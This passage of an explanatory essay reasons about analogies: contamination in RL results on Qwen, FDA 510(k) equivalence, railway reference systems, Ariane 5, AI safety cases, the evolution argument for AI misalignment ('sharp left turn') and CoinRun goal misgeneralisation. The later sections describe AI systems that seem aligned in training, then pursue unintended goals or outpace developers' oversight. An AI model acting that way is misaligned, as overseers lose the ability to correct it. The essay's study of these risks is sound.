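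Wu and colleagues then randomly generated arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen, such as long chains of fractions, squares and cubes. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than from Qwen's strength in mathematics.

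The fragments are excellent evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memory explains the gains, because the new problems are also bare calculations with long decimal answers, unlike those in MATH-500, and they needed a different reward that gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with these calculations, so random rewards could have failed even if Qwen had never seen MATH-500.

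The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the solutions Qwen produced from fragments, so Qwen may have learned to write code from the same pages as the answers. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by reciting stored answers.

### What nobody had listed

Both explanations imply that the model's training before the experiment matters. In April 2025, researchers comparing training methods varied the problems, the algorithm and the size of the model, but not Qwen's earlier training. As with the date of sale for the used cars, their comparison could not show that this earlier training mattered because it never varied.

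Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which had already found that some benchmarks may be in the training data of several models, including early versions of Qwen. Wang's team also thought their result supported earlier claims that such models can already reason before this kind of training. But people treated contamination as a reason to distrust a model's score, and apparently not a comparison between its scores before and after training. The comparison was unreliable too, because Qwen did not use everything it had memorised until the training changed how it answered. Memorisation therefore raised the score after training more than the score before it, instead of raising both equally as one would expect.

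### Evidence from 2026

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the models. They measured how well each model predicted text during training with wrong rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole, while Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen into the untrained one, layer by layer, restored many correct answers, but nothing similar happened in Llama. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

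This supports contamination, but Yan and colleagues counted a problem as memorised if Qwen got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of what they wanted to show, since a model could also move from wrong to right by adopting a better method. They accept a similar explanation for LiveMathBench, where the score rose slightly and the same problems improved whatever the reward. They attribute that gain to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

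The strongest evidence against contamination as a full explanation comes from OLMo. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used copies of one OLMo model that its developers had saved at different stages. The developers first train it on a broad collection made up mostly of web pages, then on a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text, a stage called mid-training. Mao and colleagues gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems:

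- An early copy gained less than one point on average, with either correct or random rewards.
- A copy from the end of the first stage started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones.
- A copy from soon after the start of mid-training began at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points with random rewards.

Since the problems were new, OLMo could not have memorised them. It was also one of the families in which random rewards had seemed not to work. The two results are compatible because the effect varies between runs and between copies of the model. Only four of the eight runs on the third copy did well. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than ten points on average.

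The role of clipping is also disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), as Mao and colleagues summarise it, offers a different account, in which a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer mistakes to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested this by training an earlier and a later copy of OLMo on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy still gained more than the earlier one, with 13.7 points against 2.9 on one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 on the other. The quality of the rewarded answers can't explain that difference, so something in the model itself must matter.

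Both original explanations are probably partly right. Contamination likely accounts for much of what happened on MATH-500, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the gap between Qwen and the other families to it. But a model can respond to random rewards without having seen the test if its earlier training gave it useful habits that it doesn't yet use consistently. Shao's team suggested in their original abstract that the training brings out useful reasoning, but in their February 2026 revision they warn that large gains on Qwen may not reflect improved capability.

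### What a second model adds

Suppose a training method succeeds on Qwen, and a researcher is choosing between two hypotheses. Either the method works on language models generally, or it works because of something peculiar to Qwen. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next result | Probability if the method is general | Probability if it depends on Qwen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen improves again | 95% | 95% | 1 |
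| Llama improves | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Llama does not improve | 10% | 80% | 1/8 |

She updates her odds by multiplying them by the ratio in the last column. If she starts at even odds, a hundred more successes on Qwen leave them even, because each one multiplies them by 1. A single failure on Llama makes the odds eight to one that the method depends on Qwen. More runs on Qwen show that the first success wasn't luck, but, as with underspecification, they can't show which of two hypotheses is right when both predict the same thing about Qwen.

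She can do this without knowing which variable matters. Llama differed from Qwen in both the code habit and the memorised test, so nobody at the time had to suspect either one. The second model only has to differ from the first in as many ways that might be relevant as possible. This reverses the usual advice to look for the most similar source. Similarity helps when someone has to predict one particular target from one source, but a second source that closely resembles the first adds little evidence about targets that resemble neither.

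Some models used as a second test are less independent of the first than they look. One of Wang's four models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made from a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-7B is not a specialist mathematics model, but when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 21.2% of them. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, but success in more subjects does not show that the method works on models with a different history.

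Researchers can also run other checks on Qwen alone. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely including a run with random rewards. If Qwen improves almost as much in that run, the correct answers can't be responsible for most of the gain. But researchers would still need to test another model to learn whether the rest of the gain carries over.

Llama and Qwen differ in so many ways that a failure on Llama doesn't show which difference was responsible. To find out, a researcher needs models that differ in only a few known respects, such as the saved copies of OLMo, which share a design and a size but differ in how much training they have had. It works best to test another family first, since nobody would have thought to compare stages of earlier training before the method had failed on another family. A newer Qwen model is a poor choice for either comparison.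 Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, so a researcher who adds it to her tests still has only one case for judging the effect of memorised problems.

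## Approving a system because it resembles an approved one

A regulator who approves a product because it resembles an older one usually has to write down the rule for judging similarity, so other people can check which features it compares and which it leaves out. By contrast, researchers who tested their training methods only on Qwen never had to explain why other models should respond the same way.

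In the United States, a company can often avoid proving from scratch that a new medical device is safe by persuading the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which the FDA calls the "predicate". This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. According to Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, about 98% of the devices that need a review before sale go through it.

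A device with no suitable predecessor automatically goes into class III, the strictest of the FDA's three classes. Its maker must either prove that it is safe and effective without relying on a predecessor or, if the device is eligible, use the De Novo route, which can establish a new category of lower-risk devices.

### The legal test

The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains the test, which Congress wrote into law in 1990. The new device must have the same intended use as its predecessor, and it must also meet one of these conditions:

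- It has the same technological characteristics.
- It has different ones, but they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company shows that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market.

As the differences between the two devices grow, the company must provide more evidence if those differences could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But the FDA can ask only for what it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent.

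The first condition works like a determination rule, since it assumes that devices with the same use and technology are equally safe. Under the second, resemblance is not enough, and the company may have to provide test results for the new device.

Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a preprint, traced the predecessors of 98 AI devices that help doctors read medical images. One of them, Transpara, looks for breast lesions on mammograms. Its predecessor, OsteoDetect, looks for broken bones. DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* arranges the legal test as a series of questions. Since the FDA cleared Transpara, we can work out roughly how it must have answered them:

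1. *Is the predecessor legally on the market?* Yes. The FDA had let OsteoDetect onto the market in 2018 through De Novo.
2. *Do the devices have the same intended use?* Yes. This may seem surprising, but under the FDA's guidance a different disease doesn't necessarily make a different use. Both programs help a doctor find and diagnose something suspicious in an image.
3. *Do they have the same technological characteristics?* Presumably not, since a program that has learned to find fractures would be useless on mammograms.
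4. *Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?* No. A reviewer would ask of either program how many cases it misses and how many false alarms it raises.
5. *Are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show equivalence?* Yes.

The second and fourth answers depend on how generally the reviewer describes the devices. Both devices "find suspicious things in medical images", but only one finds fractures. The law doesn't specify how general the description should be.

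The decision is defensible because of the fifth step. Tests on mammograms can show whether Transpara finds breast lesions, and OsteoDetect's success with bones adds almost nothing to that evidence. OsteoDetect mainly provides a standard to meet, and it is a rather odd one. If both programs missed 10% of cases, they still wouldn't be equally safe, because a missed wrist fracture is painful but a missed tumour can be fatal.

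### Chains of predecessors

A cleared device can serve as a predecessor in turn. According to Youssef and colleagues, Transpara became the usual predecessor for later programs that detect breast lesions, and a prostate cancer detector also descends from it. They found several other changes of task:

| New device | What it looks for | Predecessor | What the predecessor looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
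| Transpara | breast lesions | OsteoDetect | bone fractures |
| Avenda's prostate software | prostate lesions | QuantX | breast lesions |
| EchoGo Pro | coronary artery disease | Koios DS for Breast | breast lesions |
| Critical Care | air around a collapsed lung | BoneView | bone fractures |

All of these mismatches come from the 25 devices that help diagnose what they find, all of which descend from QuantX or OsteoDetect. Youssef and colleagues reported none among the other 73, which only sort images by urgency or mark suspicious areas.

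In a chain of approvals, the last device can differ greatly from the first even if each one closely resembles the one before it. In the earlier example with 20 features, three of them relevant, a source that matched on 18 had a 72% chance of matching on all three relevant ones. If each new device changes two more features, the fifth device in the chain matches the first on only 12, and the chance falls to 19%.

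Performance can drift too. Suppose the first device finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept each successor that seems up to two points worse than the device before it, because their tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference. The fifth successor might find only 80%, though every device passed. Reviewers could prevent this by also comparing each new device with the first.

Some AI devices have predecessors that use no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that more than a third of the devices it reviewed, all cleared between 2019 and 2021, originated from such a device. The practice continued in 2024, when the FDA cleared 159 AI devices through 510(k). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) identified 141 different main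 predecessors for them, and 50 of those predecessors were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Of the 155 new devices with a known predecessor, 126 relied on just one.

A predecessor without AI can be a good standard for accuracy but a poor guide to how a learned system fails. A program that measures a tumour with a fixed formula won't start treating a metal token as a sign of disease, so its years of safe use are no evidence that a neural network won't.

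Outsiders can rarely check how similar two devices are, though the FDA may know more than it publishes. None of the 98 public summaries that Youssef and colleagues examined included the instructions for labelling the training images, and 56 did not explain how the correct answers were determined. Two detectors with the same stated purpose could therefore have been trained on images labelled to different standards, like those of the hospitals in Zech's study.

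### Recalls and the case for the route

The 2023 review reports that only a few recalls might have affected the AI parts of devices. This is moderately reassuring, because one would expect many recalls if 510(k) often let dangerous AI devices through. But a company recalls a device after somebody notices a fault, and doctors may not notice that a program misses too many tumours at one hospital, because they expect any program to miss some.

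The record is also short, since the FDA cleared only four of Youssef's 98 devices before 2019. Few companies have run studies that would reveal a lack of benefit. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 AI devices from 1995 to 2023 and found reports of randomised trials for only six. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that three of the 1,357 AI devices in a later count had been tested for whether they improve patients' health.

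Approving a product because it resembles an approved one has led to at least one serious failure outside AI. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society cites metal-on-metal hip implants as a case in which people did not fully understand how new versions differed from earlier ones, with disastrous effects on patients.

Still, there is a good case for the 510(k) route. It is much faster. In 2024, the median AI device took 151 days to get through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, according to Almarie and colleagues. Part of that gap is presumably because De Novo devices are more novel and harder to review. The 510(k) route should also be cheaper, since a company can rely more on its predecessor's record and less on new clinical studies. Shapiro considers it the right approach for most medical devices.

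Approving a device because it resembles an approved one makes sense for small changes. If a company needed a full clinical trial to put a safer plug on a heart monitor, it would probably keep selling the old plug. The predecessor's record may also include rare faults that no trial of a few hundred people would find. But this argument is weaker for AI devices that change task, and many of their predecessors have little record. The median predecessor in 2024 had been on the market for only 2.2 years.

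### A railway rule that includes the conditions of use

European Union Regulation 402/2013 sets a stricter rule for railways. A company that wants to make a significant change must identify every reasonably foreseeable hazard and show that each is under control. It can show this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk directly.

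The similar system, which the regulation calls a *reference system*, can stand in for a new analysis only under these conditions:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country that is introducing the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

If the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe. It can do this with another reference system or one of the other two methods. If it can't, it must find extra safety measures for the deviations. An independent body assesses whether the company has followed the process properly.

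This rule covers the conditions of use directly, whereas the 510(k) test covers them mainly through the intended use. Brakes with an excellent record in southern Spain would not automatically count as a reference for northern Finland, where ice affects how the wheels grip. The company also makes its case separately for each hazard, so it might rely on the Spanish trains for the doors but analyse the brakes afresh. The reference must still qualify for approval, so a company can't use a system that passed decades ago under lower standards.

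The railway rule is more lenient in one way. Once a reference system meets all the conditions, the company may treat the hazards that system covers as acceptable without further analysis.

The regulation doesn't define "similar", so somebody still has to know which conditions matter. Temperature matters for brakes, but probably not for ticket-printing software.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of Ariane 5, a European rocket, shows how a rule of this kind could help and where it could fail. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket left its path, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence and at an altitude of some 3,700 metres. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) adds that the rocket behaved normally for the first 36 seconds. Then both of its inertial reference systems, which measure how a rocket is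 moving and which way it points, failed at the same time.

The Ariane 5 engineers had reused software that worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. Its alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. According to the inquiry report (copy hosted by Clemson University), this timing came from an Ariane 4 requirement that Ariane 5 did not share.

The alignment function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, or BH, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. According to the news site BTW Media, the software then converted BH into a 16-bit signed integer, a format that can hold only whole numbers in this range:

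−32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767

Early in its flight, Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory from Ariane 4 and had a much higher horizontal velocity. This pushed BH, a value related to horizontal velocity, above the limit for conversion to a 16-bit integer, and the conversion failed. As designed, the software then shut down the inertial reference unit's processor. The identical backup unit failed in the same way within about one data cycle.

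The fact that the conversion had always worked on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it would work on Ariane 5, because the trajectory, like the date of sale for the used cars, had hardly varied in the known cases. The backup didn't help, because an identical unit protects against a broken part but not against an error both units share.

Neither the FDA's 510(k) test nor the railway rule applied to rockets. If the 510(k) test had, the software might well have passed at the third question, without any new data, because it had the same purpose and design on both rockets. A careful reviewer could still have objected that a new trajectory amounts to a new use. Under the railway rule, the new trajectory would have been a difference in operational conditions, and the engineers would have had to show that the software was at least as safe on it as on the old one.

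They would have done this only if somebody had thought of the trajectory as an operational condition for the software. The rocket's designers obviously knew it would fly differently. But BTW Media reports that the specification for the inertial system left out Ariane 5's trajectory data, and that the most realistic tests simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. The board, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*, says adequate analysis and testing of the inertial system or the complete flight control system could have detected the problem. That seems right, since investigators later reproduced the failure by simulation.

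A programmer wrote the conversion in Ariane's software, and anyone who read it could have worked out the largest value it would accept. A neural network may have limits too, but nobody writes them down, so engineers usually have to find them by testing. If engineers can overlook an explicit limit in a short piece of code, it must be even easier to overlook one in a network.

### Safety cases for AI

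A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes templates for AI safety cases. One of the argument types it lists has the form "X is similar to Y, Y is safe, so X is safe".

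Lee and colleagues give the example of a new AI tool for diagnosis. Hospitals have used an older tool safely for two years, and the new one has the same model architecture and the same process for checking its data. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe too. Lee and colleagues say such an argument needs careful justification and warn that analogies get weaker as the systems diverge "in architecture or context".

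The railway rule is a good way to see what this example lacks:

| Condition for a reference system | The hospital example |
|---|---|
| Proven in use and still approvable | two years of safe use, but no word on current approval |
| Similar functions and interfaces | same architecture and data checks, but a new interface |
| Similar operational conditions | unspecified |
| Similar environmental conditions | unspecified |

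The developer treats the interface as a minor change, but the railway rule would probably require assessing it as a deviation. The change could easily matter, because if the old tool showed doctors a probability and the new one shows only "clear" or "suspicious", they may stop looking closely at images marked "clear".

Sharing an architecture is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since D'Amour's 50 networks had the same architecture and still differed on pixelated photographs. The argument would be much stronger if the new tool used the same trained network in similar hospitals with similar scanners.

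Lee and colleagues found a related weakness in the studies they reviewed. Authors often claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples has this problem. A developer concludes that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but wide use does not show that a model is safe.

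### From one version of a language model to the next

In another of their examples, the new model is an update of two earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year. The new model does at least as well as those versions did on their safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe. A developer could make this argument in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests.

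The earlier versions really have been in use, so this is better than a comparison with a model whose safety nobody has established. But their good record may have depended on something that has since changed. Suppose the benchmark measures how often a model agrees to help with dangerous requests, such as writing software for an attack. Here are some invented figures:

| | Old version | New version |
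|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests it agrees to help with | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those it is able to carry out | 0% | 40% |
| Dangerous requests that get useful help | 0% | 2% |

The new version does twice as well on the benchmark, but it gives useful help with two in every hundred dangerous requests, while the old one helped with none. The old version was safe because it was incompetent, so a year of safe use couldn't show how a more competent version would behave. Safe use of a second earlier version would add little evidence if that version was incompetent too.

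The templates help with this because they separate arguments that a model can't cause serious harm from arguments that safeguards prevent it from doing so. A developer who had used the first kind for the old version would see that she needed the second kind for the new one, and would have to test her safeguards against the new model's abilities.

Changes in how people use the model also matter. A chatbot's bad answer may do no harm if somebody reads it before acting on it, but the same model with access to a company's email could act on its own mistake. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the conditions under which a safety claim holds, for example that only authorised employees use the system and that it handles only text. Some of their templates also require the system to halt, or switch to another safe state, when it leaves those conditions. Developers should choose that state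 carefully because halting can itself be dangerous. Ariane's inertial units halted when BH went out of range, which left the rocket without guidance.

When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice. The safety case then describes a version of the system that is no longer in use.

The FDA can now authorise updates to an AI device before they happen, if the company specifies in a *predetermined change control plan* how it intends to update the algorithm. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A plan can cover a foreseeable change, such as retraining a detector on images from a new scanner. It is less suited to a language model whose developers discover some of its abilities only after training it.

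## Human evolution as the precedent for AI training

Some researchers fear that a language model much more capable than today's would have unintended goals as well as unforeseen abilities. Nobody has such a system to examine, so they argue by analogy with human evolution, which produced general intelligence.

Nate Soares (2022) gives a well-known version of the argument in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favoured *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Both habits spread their genes, though no ape could have understood why. When humans became clever enough to understand, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

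Written out as an argument from one case, it looks like this:

- Natural selection favoured fitness and produced intelligent minds, which pursued other things once conditions changed.
- AI training favours whatever developers reward, and may also produce intelligent minds.
- Therefore, those minds will pursue other things once conditions change.

Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intended. Soares predicts that an AI can seem aligned throughout training and then stop being aligned when it becomes much more capable.

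### Goals and the jump in ability

Soares also argues from human evolution that abilities can rise very suddenly. Humans came to surpass every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. They reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the intelligence they already had was general enough. He expects some AI to make a similar leap in ability and its alignment to fail at the same time, a combination he calls a "sharp left turn".

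An AI might improve slowly over many years and still have the wrong goals, or improve overnight and keep the right ones. A sudden jump would make wrong goals more dangerous, since developers would have less time to notice them, but it wouldn't make the goals wrong.

### Refuting "always"

Human evolution refutes the claim that selecting for something always produces a mind that pursues it, just as one grey crow would refute "all crows are black". The differences between humans and computers don't matter here, because the claim covers both.

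But the developer can weaken the claim to "nearly always", and one counterexample is hardly any evidence against that. To predict that AI training will fail in the same way, Soares needs a reason to think that it shares whatever caused the failure in evolution. Hesse's causal condition and Norton's facts of analogy both require such a reason. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) similarly accepts evolution as an existence proof for claims about learning algorithms in general, but thinks it is a poor guide to how one particular algorithm will behave.

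Soares's reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so many kinds of training push a mind towards the same abilities. He calls the purpose the mind uses those abilities for "a free parameter", and argues that nothing pulls the mind as strongly towards its developers' goals.

If Soares's reason is right, it applies to both natural selection and AI training. But then the prediction depends on that reason, and the apes only illustrate it. The reason also seems incomplete, because developers do put pressure on an AI's goals when they penalise behaviour they dislike. It is more convincing for situations that developers can't observe or haven't thought to test.

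### Why humans pulled ahead

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that the human jump in ability had a cause that AI training lacks. Natural selection shapes an animal's knowledge only indirectly, by shaping a brain that learns, and when the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Humans overcame this limit by passing knowledge on through culture.

Pope estimates how much faster culture accumulates updates than natural selection does. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of them, that leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one from natural selection.

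AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they throw away. Pope therefore expects progress to be more continuous. He points out that OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AIs that help develop better AIs would be doing something much like what humans did when they worked out how to teach one another. Pope had already accepted that this could make progress very fast, but he thinks it bears little resemblance to human culture and sees no reason why alignment should break down at the same time.

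Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. As well as passing ideas on, people judge which ones make sense, discard the others and build on what remains. An AI that could do all of this without help might go far beyond existing human knowledge. In January 2025, Byrnes thought no publicly available model could do so to any significant degree, but he warned that this assessment might soon be out of date.

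### Is the human case evidence at all?

Pope concluded that there is no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting AI. Mowshowitz thought this was far too strong. He argued that if humans had improved gradually over millions of years and consciously tried to spread their genes, people would surely have found that reassuring about AI, so the fact that this didn't happen must be at least a little worrying.

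Pope answered that Soares's argument depends on the human sharp left turn being likely if something general about optimisation causes such turns, in AI as well as in evolution, and unlikely otherwise. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because culture explains it. He considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible, and says it would overturn almost all of his models of how optimisation processes gain abilities.

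Some invented probabilities show that both of them can be right. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in G.

| | Probability if G is true | Probability if G is false | Confidence in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left turn (what happened) | 99.9% | 95% | 51% |
| No sharp left turn | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

The alternative history would have been very good news, as Mowshowitz says. But the actual history raises confidence in G by only about one point, which is close to Pope's "no evidence". This result depends on the assumption that culture would have produced such a turn 95% of the time without G. If the figure were 30%, confidence would rise to 77%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that percentage, since there is only one human history.

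### A brain that grew up with ice cream

Pope also objects to the claim about goals. The packing house's sorter learned its rule at orchard A and was then used on different apples from orchard C. Pope argues that a modern person's brain learned everything in the modern world, not in prehistoric Africa, so it is more like a second sorter trained from the start on apples from orchard C. We would expect the two sorters to behave differently, and we can't infer from that difference how the first would have handled new apples.

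Mowshowitz didn't find this comforting. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, and if the outcome depends so heavily on what a learner experiences, those changes could alter it.

Pope's distinction is good, but the taste for sugar is inherited. Evolution shaped it in an environment where sweet foods were nutritious, and that taste now makes ice cream rewarding to children. The human case therefore seems to be a guide to what happens when designers keep a reward while the learner's surroundings change, though it is a worse guide to what a finished system will do in new surroundings.

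Byrnes rewrites the story with a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She can't give them that goal directly, so she gives them drives such as hunger, pain and a liking for sweetness, and checks that these work well in the Africa of the time. When she returns today, she finds video games, birth control and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Ev corresponds to the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning corresponds to the training of an AI.

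In his story, humans changed their own conditions by inventing ice cream and condoms, whereas somebody else changed the conditions in the X-ray and letter-puzzle examples. An engineer following the European railway rule has to compare the old and new operating conditions, and she can't do that if the system itself has yet to invent the new ones.

But Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes accepts that developers can watch an AI much more closely, and that this matters a great deal, but he doubts they will be able to keep up with an AI that works out new things by itself.

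### A success, by another measure

People disagree about whether evolution failed. In the other examples, they at least agreed about the known case, that John's car was worth $3,500 and that the monkeys tolerated TGN1412.

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. He measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He thinks condom use doesn't change this because only the total counts. He also argues that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that stopped having children, but he knows of none.

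A reader replied that natural selection favours genes for becoming more common relative to their rivals, not for being numerous. A gene can give its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species while slightly reducing the number that every member has, carriers included. Such a gene will spread until everybody has it, even if the species then dies out. Measured by relative frequency, people who could have many more children and choose not to are failures. Cannell answered that selection between larger groups works against such genes. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a reply to him, argues that selection between groups contributed very little to the design of humans.

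In *A lot of people want kids*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares look at what people want rather than how many people there are. They point out that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who cared about genetic fitness would pay the sperm banks. They also imagine a treatment that prevents every illness by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with something else. They expect that most parents would eventually be delighted with it, even though the child would no longer carry their genes.

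The reader seems to be right about how natural selection works, and Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about what people want. Cannell's question is still a reasonable one to ask about AI, because someone who worries that AI will wipe out humanity cares about the result, and a system with slightly wrong motives might still produce a good one. But his result for human evolution only covers the period up to now, and Yudkowsky and Soares think technology will keep widening the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

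### Wolves, dogs and chimpanzees

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as the source case instead of evolution in the wild. (Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all of a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors.) Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, much as developers choose rewards and training data. They have produced many breeds that hardly ever attack people unprovoked, though the essay admits that a superintelligent dog might still replace us with better owners.

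Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, would prefer that people stop relying on such comparisons. He gives the example of a researcher who compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may tear your face off when it grows up. He thinks a golden retriever would have been an equally valid choice but would have given the opposite impression. He accepts evolution as evidence that unintended goals are logically possible, but not that they are plausible. He bases his own expectations on current language models, which learn from human writing and which companies select for being helpful.

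One commenter objected that this is also reasoning by analogy, with today's models as the source. That seems correct, and future models may differ from today's in important ways. But today's models are a much closer comparison than an ape, and researchers can run experiments on them.

| | What the outcome depends on | Expectation for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | whether anything fixes a mind's goals as firmly as its abilities | goals fail when abilities leap |
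| Pope | whether each learner's knowledge is lost | no jump like the human one |
| Mowshowitz | whether a fast learner outruns the process that should control it | a jump is still likely enough to worry about |
| Byrnes | whether a learner can change its own circumstances | surprising goals, perhaps bad ones |
| Cannell | the total result, whatever the motives | success is possible |
| Barnett | how companies actually train and use AI | fairly cooperative systems |

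Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that natural selection had to fit its results into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly. They think genuine friendship evolved partly because it was a simple way to make an animal look like a good friend. Gradient descent can store many patterns of friendly conversation, so it can make an AI seem friendly with less need for real friendship.

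People who conclude from evolution only that the result probably won't match the target can consistently cite it when it went wrong and dismiss it when it went right, though this may look unfair. But they can't use human history to predict what an AI will pursue instead.

### The coin at the end of the level

A video game experiment avoids most of these disputes because it tests a learned system directly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must collect one coin at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle, and the coin is the only source of reward.

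Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game until they reliably reached the end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

During training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward, so nobody could tell from the agent's training record which of them it had learned. This is another example of underspecification, this time involving goals rather than rules for reading X-rays. Langosco and colleagues distinguished *goal misgeneralisation* from a loss of skill. They counted it as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent missed the coin but still reached the end.

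When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of levels. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the agent was trying to get the coin. An agent that runs to the end may also pick up a coin along the way.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The more often they did this, the less often the agents later ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the training levels need not cover every position. When they trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent later found the coin wherever it was.

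It follows that a developer who suspects the right variable can do a lot about it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes why the problem is so easy to miss otherwise. Call a level *distinguishing* if going to the end does not earn the coin. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and a share β of the levels the agent meets later. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, one that always runs to the end and never touches a misplaced coin earns

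1 − α in training, and 1 − β in use

If α is 0.1% and β is 95%, the agent loses one thousandth of the reward in training and nearly all of it afterwards, so training barely penalises the wrong goal. The paper's remedy is to concentrate training on levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned. An agent that runs to the end has no regret on ordinary levels and a great deal on the rare distinguishing ones, so training would keep returning to those. But this requires a supply of distinguishing levels, and someone must first think of moving the coin to create them.

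### The same failure in language models

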